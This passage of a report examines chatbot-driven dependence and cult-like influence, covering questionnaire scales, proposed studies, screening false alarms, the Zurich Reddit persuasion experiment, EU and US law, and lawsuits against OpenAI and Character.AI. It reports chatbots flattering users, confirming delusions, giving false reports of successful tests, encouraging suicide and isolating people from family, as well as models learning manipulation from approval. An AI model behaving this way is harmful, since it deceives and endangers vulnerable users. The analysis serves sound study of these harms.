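A person's later judgement of the influence is valuable evidence but not conclusive. People may endorse all of it while they are still affected and reinterpret even the good parts as abuse after they leave, so it helps to ask them more than once.

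### Scales of abuse in groups

*The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (Chambers, Langone and colleagues, 1994) introduced the first questionnaire of this kind. It has 28 statements about groups, chosen from an initial 112. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all characteristic") to 5 ("very characteristic"). The statements fall into four sets of seven, on compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. They cover, for example, whether members live together, whether they must consult leaders about decisions, and whether leaving means damnation.

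The researchers tested the scale on 308 former members of 101 groups. Its Cronbach's alpha was .81, where values close to 1 mean that people who score high on some items also score high on the others. This consistency doesn't show that the items measure abuse, because general resentment of a former group could also produce it. Most respondents had contacted organisations that warn about cults, and nobody from an ordinary group took part. However, Chambers and colleagues cite a master's thesis in which former members of a church that many people call a cult scored much higher than former members of a mainstream Christian student group.

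*Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale* (Saldaña, Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues, 2017) identifies several faults in the older scale. One item is about whether gaining political power is a major goal of the group, which isn't abuse. Another is about whether the group uses "mind control", a term people understand differently. The scale also covers the group as a whole, so a member can report abuse that only others suffered.

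In their replacement, respondents rate how often the group did each of 31 things to them, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("continually"). The items cover isolation, control of information, control over personal life, emotional abuse, indoctrination, and the imposition of a single authority. Among 138 former members of 66 groups, the scale's internal consistency (alpha) was .94. The 63% who had contacted cult-awareness organisations reported no more abuse than the rest, which is some evidence against the suspicion that such organisations teach people to remember their groups as abusive.

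But the scores had no clear relationship with people's current distress. Saldaña and colleagues suggest that too much time had passed since people left their groups (12 years on average) or that most scores were too close to the top of the scale to reveal a pattern. All the respondents had identified themselves as former members of abusive or overly controlling groups, so the study can't show how members of strict but harmless groups would score. *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023) reports a later scale that distinguished well between 946 victims of group abuse and 534 former group members who weren't victims. It measures abuse that members themselves committed, which would suit AI-centred groups whose members put pressure on one another.

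Steven Hassan and colleagues tested the BITE model with a 132-item questionnaire, described in Psychiatric Times' *A New Framework* (2022). They recruited 1,044 people online, 82% of whom were former members of groups such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, Scientology and multi-level marketing companies. One main factor, which they named "authoritarian control", explained 35% of the variation in answers. The article describes no comparison group, so the result doesn't show that a high total score distinguishes a harmful group from a merely demanding one.

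Cut-off scores need care. The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA) gives a cut-off of 74 for a slightly modified version of the 1994 scale, but someone who chose the middle answer to all 28 items would score 84, which counts as abusive. ICSA warns against using the scores to classify groups. Saldaña and colleagues give the same warning about their 2017 scale, because experiences differ within a group and groups change over time.

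These scales would probably underrate a chatbot's influence on someone who uses it alone. If a user gave the 1994 scale's highest score to 11 items and the lowest to the 17 that seemed to require a group, the total would be 72, just below the cut-off, however thoroughly the chatbot's persona controlled their thinking. Replacing "leader" with "chatbot" would only partly help. The most frequent kind of abuse in the 2017 study was the imposition of a single authority, which averaged 3.78 out of 4, but a flattering chatbot seldom gives orders. Its user could also truthfully answer "not at all" to questions about humiliation or punishment.

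Researchers would need new questionnaire items, such as "The chatbot has told me that people who doubt my ideas aren't ready for them" or "I have kept a chat going because I thought ending it would hurt the chatbot". They would also need to test the items on contented heavy users, because an item that these users endorse as often as people under cult-like influence do can't distinguish the two groups.

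### Questionnaires on dependence

Questionnaires on dependence suit a lone user better than measures that presuppose a group. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) counts at least seven. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 items and was developed with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Another has eight items on excessive trust in a chatbot, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, this eight-item scale has no clinical cut-off, so it can't be used to determine what percentage of people are dependent.

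Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, tested 20 items on samples of 547 and 687 Chinese students. The items cover loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, use of the chatbot to improve one's mood, and negative effects on one's life. Alphas ranged from .86 to .94.

None of these questionnaires would reliably detect cult-like influence, because they barely cover what a person believes or whom they have stopped trusting. They may even miss some severe dependence. For example, a man who thinks he and his chatbot are about to save the world sees no reason to use it less. If he has never tried to, he can truthfully deny having difficulty cutting down.

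The opposite error is to label heavy but harmless use as addiction. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, more than half of them on university students. Many used scales adapted from those for addiction to social media, smartphones or computers, and one used seven items from a scale for fast food. The reviewers object that most scales built this way rest on the untested assumption that problematic chatbot use resembles gambling or gaming.

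They also found scales that combine measures of different things into one score. One included the statements "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Agreeing with the first is a sign of dependence and agreeing with the second is a sign of attachment, but agreeing with the third may only mean that the person finds ChatGPT useful. A satisfied researcher could therefore get the same total score as someone who can't stop using it.

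The scale by Chen, Wang and colleagues has a similar problem. Its "uncontrollability" items are partly about frequent use, and they correlated .44 with how often students used chatbots, compared with .21 for the items on negative effects. A student who uses a chatbot for every assignment could therefore score high on uncontrollability without being any worse off.

A deliberately absurd questionnaire shows that good statistics are weak evidence that a scale measures a real problem. Researchers writing for the University of Derby took questionnaires on Facebook addiction and replaced "Facebook" with "offline friends". The new scale was relatively internally consistent and gave stable results over time. Yet it included items such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends", which most people would consider a sign of having good friends.

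The evidence is better on which questionnaire items to distrust. In *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, Maurage, Billieux and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 190,335 schoolchildren in 40 countries. They separated two criteria, being preoccupied with social media and needing more and more of it, from the others, such as conflict or failed attempts to stop. The first two had almost no relationship with psychological problems, poor sleep or dissatisfaction with life, and the others had only a weak one. The data are from 2017 and concern social media, but chatbot scales use many of the same criteria.

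*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that chatbot use should be called addictive only with convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning. That is a sensible standard for a diagnosis, but for research it would be enough to score hours, attachment, control and harm separately and see which correlate. As *GAI hallucinations and user dependence* notes, even someone who distrusts a chatbot's answers may be unable to limit their use of it.

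### A study that could find an effect

A better study would recruit people before anything had gone wrong. It might enrol several thousand adults soon after they open an account or set up a persona, and follow them for at least a year. One comparison group would be people who hardly use chatbots but are similar in age, loneliness, sleep, drug use and psychiatric history. Another would be people who use chatbots just as heavily, but for work. If only the people with personas lost touch with friends, hours of use alone couldn't explain the difference.

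Monthly surveys should ask about concrete events. "How many hours did you sleep last night?" will produce more reliable data than "Have you become unwell?" In the study of 185 reports of harm, Morrin and colleagues measured how well pairs of raters agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was .80 for loss of sleep and .74 for admission to hospital, but .52 for delusions and .35 for whether someone had developed a new mental illness.

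At the start, each participant would also name a relative or friend to answer the same questions about them. Relatives in the 185 reports mentioned isolation far more often than users did, but the two groups were describing different people. If both described the same person, researchers could tell a difference in viewpoint from a difference in how severe the cases were. People in the comparison groups should name someone too, because relatives who dislike chatbots may blame the technology for any change they notice.

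Donated chat logs would help show the order of events, such as whether a persona began to disparage a user's family before or after the user stopped calling them. The people or models labelling the logs shouldn't know who later came to harm. Single labels would still be unreliable, though the model that Moore and colleagues used agreed with human raters nearly as well (.57 on the same kind of scale) as the raters agreed with one another (.61).

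None of this directly tests whether leaving is hard. To test that, researchers could randomly assign half of the willing participants to spend two weeks without their persona, while the other half carry on as usual. They would record who went back to it early, how people felt and whether they saw more of their friends. They would have to leave out anyone who is in crisis or needs a chatbot because of a disability.

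Rarer harms require larger studies. By the standard formula, a study would need about 1,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13% in the share who lose a close friend. For the same chance of detecting a doubling of psychotic episodes, from 1 to 2 per 1,000 people, it would need about 23,500 in each group. A study of 5,000 people could therefore detect such a rise in lost friendships but would reveal very little about psychosis. To study psychosis, researchers would need national health records or a company's help.

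Changes to AI models can serve as natural experiments because they alter people's exposure without researchers' involvement. In April 2025, paying subscribers got ChatGPT's wider memory nearly eight weeks before free users got a lighter version. Suppose that during that gap new cases of some harm rose from 10 to 16 per 10,000 among subscribers and from 8 to 10 per 10,000 among free users. The estimated effect of memory would be the subscribers' rise of 6 minus the free users' rise of 2, or 4 per 10,000. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as press coverage.

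This estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That might not hold, because OpenAI released its flattering update during those weeks and subscribers may have used it more. Researchers would also need records of harm from before April. The need for such earlier records is the main reason to have a study running before the next change.

Researchers can also study what happens when a model is retired. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, they could have compared its devoted users with equally heavy users of other models. They would have had to follow both groups for months, because losing a companion may hurt at first even if the person is better off later. They would also have had to check whether people had recreated the persona elsewhere and so hadn't really lost it. Outside developers are due to lose access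 to the last versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, so researchers could plan ahead to study users of any companion apps that still depend on them.

### Screening a million conversations

A company might have a model search its users' conversations for cult-like influence instead of running the surveys. The difficulty is false alarms, as with OpenAI's counts of users in crisis.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is a real case, and that the detector catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of all other conversations (its specificity). These figures are invented and generous. In a million conversations, they would give the following results:

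| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. If real cases were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% would be correct. Catching every real case would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%, because nearly all the errors come from the large number of harmless conversations. Raising specificity to 99.9% would make 47% of the flags correct.

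Having a human reader check every flagged conversation also helps. If the reader were as accurate as the detector, 810 real cases and about 100 false ones would remain, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But this assumes that the reader and the detector make unrelated mistakes, and both might mistake a novelist's dialogue with an imaginary prophet for a real case.

Flagging people is harder than flagging conversations. Someone who has 200 harmless conversations a year, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 87% chance of at least one. Heavy users would therefore look suspicious simply because they have more conversations.

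False alarms also inflate estimates of how common the problem is. Here the detector flags about 1.1% of conversations, eleven times the true rate. A company can subtract the false alarms it expects, but only if it knows the specificity very precisely. If it believed the specificity was 99.1% when it was really 99%, it would estimate 2.1 cases per 1,000 instead of 1. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless conversations checked by hand, whereas the published check of Anthropic's ratings used 50 conversations.

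A detector could still be useful for comparing two versions of a model, if false alarms are about equally common with both. It could also select conversations for closer study, or prompt a chatbot to suggest a break, which does little harm if the user is fine. At 8% accuracy, it would be far too unreliable to justify closing accounts or telephoning someone's family.

### Privacy and consent

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so a donated log may be the most private document a person owns. Moore and colleagues made every question in their survey optional, including the request for logs. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from the logs it passed on before the researchers saw them. That is good practice, but a distinctive story can identify someone without a name. The logs also describe wives, colleagues and children who never agreed to take part. Donors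 should be able to delete passages and know whether a company's model will process the rest.

Consent is difficult when a study is about people whose judgement may be failing. A deluded user might donate logs to give the persona a wider audience, or withdraw because its messages describe the researchers as enemies. Such withdrawals would also bias the results by removing the worst cases from the data. Researchers could ask at the start, while participants are well, whether a relative they have named may keep answering questions if they drop out. Participants should still be able to revoke that permission, even if that weakens the study. Researchers also need to decide beforehand what they will do if they find a plan for suicide, and to tell participants plainly if nobody will read their logs for months.

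Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it, without users' knowledge or consent. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to infer the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

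The forum's rules require people to disclose AI-written comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and they made it public in April 2025. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI-written comments had changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. They argued that the question was important and that they couldn't have tested it realistically if people had known. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After protests, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

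Their scientific argument has some force, because the posters were arguing about things they cared about in a place they had chosen, while paid participants read what they are given. But the posters had agreed to hear other people's arguments, not to confide in a fictitious rape survivor or have a model profile them. The team could not tell who was vulnerable or follow up with anyone it upset. It also learned only that people had publicly acknowledged a change of view, not whether the change lasted.

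The eight-week experiment on basic income also did not need complete secrecy. It kept the chatbot's argument hidden but warned participants that they might see persuasive material. Such a warning may make people more guarded, but researchers can estimate that effect by varying how much they tell participants in advance, and explain everything at the end. Openness is even more important in a study of cult-like influence, which would need participants and their relatives to answer personal questions for a year.

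## Legal duties and disputed questions of social harm

Unlike researchers, who can wait for better evidence, regulators and courts have to decide with the evidence they have. Some laws require a claimant to prove that a chatbot injured someone, while under others it is enough to show that a company left out a notice.

| Legal route | Who brings the case | What they have to show | Possible penalty or award |
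|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National regulators | Manipulation that distorts decisions and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's companion law | The state attorney general | A missing suicide protocol or missing notices | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's companion law | Anyone injured by a violation | A violation and an injury resulting from it | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
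| Product liability and negligence | Injured people or their families | A defect or carelessness that helped cause an actual injury | Compensation |

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

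1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

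A regulator therefore has to show both process harm and outcome harm. The harm need not have happened yet, but there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly enough that the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate people by gaming human feedback in training, even if its developer didn't intend this. That could include flattery learned from users' approval. The Commission excludes incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. It makes a similar exception for accidental falsehoods if the company has warned users and the system isn't meant for sensitive uses such as health. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test for its April 2025 update would count against the company, but a regulator would still have to show that the update was likely to cause significant harm.

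Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it accumulates and whether it can be reversed. In one European Commission example, the ban can apply to a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. In another, a companion app is allowed because its humanlike manner keeps users engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A regulator could not tell these apps apart by their design alone. The mild attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured after four weeks would probably not count as significant harm.

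Rare harm is another difficulty, because regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, and the average ChatGPT user doesn't become deluded. But when manipulation is personalised, the guidelines also allow regulators to consider the effect on particular individuals, and chatbots adapt to almost every user.

A second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since people with these vulnerabilities may already be less able to protect themselves. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still breach the first ban.

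Neither ban applies to lawful persuasion, such as a chatbot openly using accurate facts to argue against a conspiracy theory. The bans probably do not cover the imaginary gym chatbot that shames a member into renewing either, because an unwanted membership is rarely a significant harm. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so it may suit that case better. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

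### American laws on companion chatbots

Twelve American states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. Companies must also tell every user that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (required at most once a day) and every three hours if it continues. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires a suicide protocol, but it requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors. Companies must notify adults only if a reasonable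 person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human.

These notices would do little to help many of the people described in earlier sections. Allan Brooks already knew that Lawrence was a chatbot. Spiralists are drawn to their personas because the personas are AI, so a reminder that "this is not a human" would not contradict their beliefs. A notice that the chatbot tends to agree with its users would be more relevant, but neither law requires one.

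The laws also differ in what they cover. New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so makers of general-purpose chatbots could argue that they are exempt. California's definition covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which fits general-purpose chatbots better. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some key products exempted from state safety rules.

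Newer laws regulate the relationship between chatbots and users, mainly for children. Oregon's law will require companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington's law restricts chatbots from asking minors to buy things to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*.

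California's legislature went further in 2026 by passing Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports that the bill passed 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, then went to the governor for signature. It would make companies liable for failing to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children, or against manipulative replies that tend to foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family. These harms are much closer to dependence and cult-like influence than those a suicide protocol addresses, but the bill wouldn't protect adults.

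### The lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI rely on older law. In California, a design defect claim requires proof that the product was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks that the company knew or should have known about. A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness. None of these claims requires intent to harm, but in each case the defect or carelessness must have been a substantial factor in causing the injury.

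In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Brooks's lawsuit among the cases. Coordination lets one court oversee the preparation of the cases but does not decide whether any claim is right. In the autumn, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

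Four of the twelve cases also allege that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. This may be harder to prove than a defect because the aid or encouragement must be deliberate. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT, had been suicidal before he used it, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

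Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of a related one in state court, but the judge refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling addressed the overlap between the two cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

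Another woman got a faster remedy after saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks while the court considered a longer ban. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that she claimed to be in immediate danger. Such orders are temporary, so a judge can make one before anyone has proved what caused the delusions.

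In the best-known case against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

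Causation will probably be the hardest part of the cases that remain. A civil claimant has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm. When an illness has many causes, courts sometimes interpret this as requiring a doubling of risk. If heavy chatbot use doubled the rate of psychosis, half of the cases among heavy users would be due to it. If it raised the rate by 50%, only a third would be, and no claimant could win on that statistic alone, even though thousands of people might have been harmed. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how heavy use affects the rate. Claimants therefore rely on transcripts, which can show a chatbot urging someone on but not what the person would have done without it.

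### The attorneys general's letter

Forty-two attorneys general wrote to 13 companies on 9 December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI's parent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*. They objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs". According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), their legal theory is that such outputs may count as "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure users, and that existing state laws already require companies to warn of risks and not to sell defective products. The Verge's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI* reports that the companies had until 16 January 2026 to respond.

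The letter may matter in later lawsuits because a company that received it would find it hard to claim that it had no warning of the risk. However, the letter did not create new law or prove harm.

### What developers have committed to

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm at scale could reasonably result. The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro, the model used in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, had not reached this threshold.

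This threshold suits election interference or mass fraud but fits flattering chatbots poorly, because a few users can become deluded without anyone misusing the model. A model could therefore stay well below the threshold and still contribute to cases like Brooks's.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks listed in its framework in April 2025, the same month as the flattering update. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and guidelines for model behaviour. It has since added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests and introduced parental controls and reminders to take breaks. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

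Companies usually measure for themselves whether such changes work. Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations, which provided some outside evidence that OpenAI's newer models reply better, but not that fewer people come to harm.

### Choosing dependence or an unusual faith

Adults are free to join a silent monastery, stay in an all-consuming marriage or give their savings to a guru, so it would be odd to forbid them from using chatbot companions, which many users say improve their lives. If a state fined companies for encouraging strange beliefs, it would have to decide which beliefs count as strange. Religious belief has particularly strong protection in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Ballard* (1944) that a jury may not decide whether someone's religious beliefs are true.

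However, a choice deserves less deference if the person lacks important information or can't reverse it. Someone may think a persona has recognised their special destiny when the model says this only because its training favoured replies that people like. A lone user may also ask only the persona what happened to people who left, whereas a monk can ask older monks.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman, who died by suicide in 2025. The case shows how hard it is to distinguish religious belief from delusion. A court could avoid judging whether her beliefs were true by asking whether the chatbot responded properly to signs of danger, since even someone who shares such beliefs can get help for a person at risk.

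The same approach would work for dependence. Companies could let adults have an AI partner but prevent it from pleading with them when they want to leave. Freedom to choose also justifies less when the choice harms other people, such as Suzanne Adams, who never chose to have her son discuss her with a chatbot.

### Responsibility for unintended beliefs

A company can't foresee everything that a billion people will conclude from its product. Users supply many of the ideas, and some were ill before they started using it. If companies had to pay damages for every false belief, they might make chatbots refuse to discuss religion, grief or speculative physics, and the many people who discuss these subjects sensibly would lose out. The European Commission accepts part of this argument, since it doesn't hold companies responsible for outside events in a user's life that the companies could neither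 control nor reasonably foresee.

But manufacturers are routinely held liable for injuries they never intended. A ladder maker has to test the rungs even though it doesn't want anyone to fall. OpenAI's own testers gave it some warning before the April 2025 update. By the end of that year, the press, researchers and 42 attorneys general had described the risk publicly.

It seems fairer to hold a company responsible for particular failures than for a user's belief. Brooks's theory was partly his own, but the false reports of successful tests came from ChatGPT. The case against a company is also stronger when the harm happened after the company had learned of the problem and had a practical way to reduce it.

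### Rare severe harm and common benefit

In Pew's survey, more chatbot users thought that chatbots had helped their happiness than hurt it. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns against moral panic and blanket bans, and favours parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Restrictions also harm some people, such as a teenager who has nobody else to talk to at night, but these harms rarely lead to court cases.

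Some people reply that no number of slightly better evenings makes up for a child's death. Others would weigh the total benefits against the total harms, as governments do when they set speed limits. This disagreement often doesn't need settling, because a company can reduce the risk without withdrawing its chatbot. The replays support this, since the newest models differed greatly in how often they endorsed delusions.

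The harder choices concern safeguards that also do harm. Adam's Law would require companies to notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm. A notification could save a life, but a false alarm could expose a teenager's secrets to a violent parent. False alarms would be common with a detector like the one in the earlier example.

### Withdrawing a model

The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had a reasonable complaint. OpenAI had sold them a chatbot with a warm manner, some had built their daily lives around it, and then the company withdrew it. People can grieve for a chatbot whether or not it has feelings. Losing it suddenly could also be dangerous for someone who confides in nobody else.

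Keeping the model also harms people, including future users who would become attached to it or have a delusion confirmed. If attachment alone gave people a right to a product, the companies that fostered the most dependence would have the best excuse for never fixing their products.

So the harm to attached users is mainly a reason to withdraw a model carefully. OpenAI gave no warning when it first tried to withdraw the model in August 2025, and about two weeks' notice before the final removal. Two weeks is short for someone who has talked to a persona every day for a year. Companies could give several months' notice, stop new users from starting with the model, let people save their conversations and direct those who are struggling to human help. But if a model is actively encouraging suicide, two weeks is too long to wait before removing it.

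### The words "cult" and "psychosis"

A frightening label such as "AI psychosis" can help people recognise what is happening to them. It is easier to remember and search for than a careful clinical description, and a relative who hears it may realise that someone needs a doctor.

Words like "psychosis" and "cult" can also keep people from seeking help. Someone with a demanding but false theory may know they aren't hallucinating and decide that advice about psychosis doesn't apply to them. Someone who calls their persona a friend may not ask for help if they expect to be told they have joined a cult. An accusation can also reinforce the persona's claim that outsiders don't understand, as it did when Brooks's brother challenged him.

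Both effects are plausible, and researchers could measure them fairly easily. A support service could randomly show people one of two adverts, "Worried about AI psychosis?" or "Has a chatbot taken over your life?", and count how many people respond to each and how many stay in contact. Until someone does this, it makes sense to ask a person about sleep, money and friends before labelling their beliefs.
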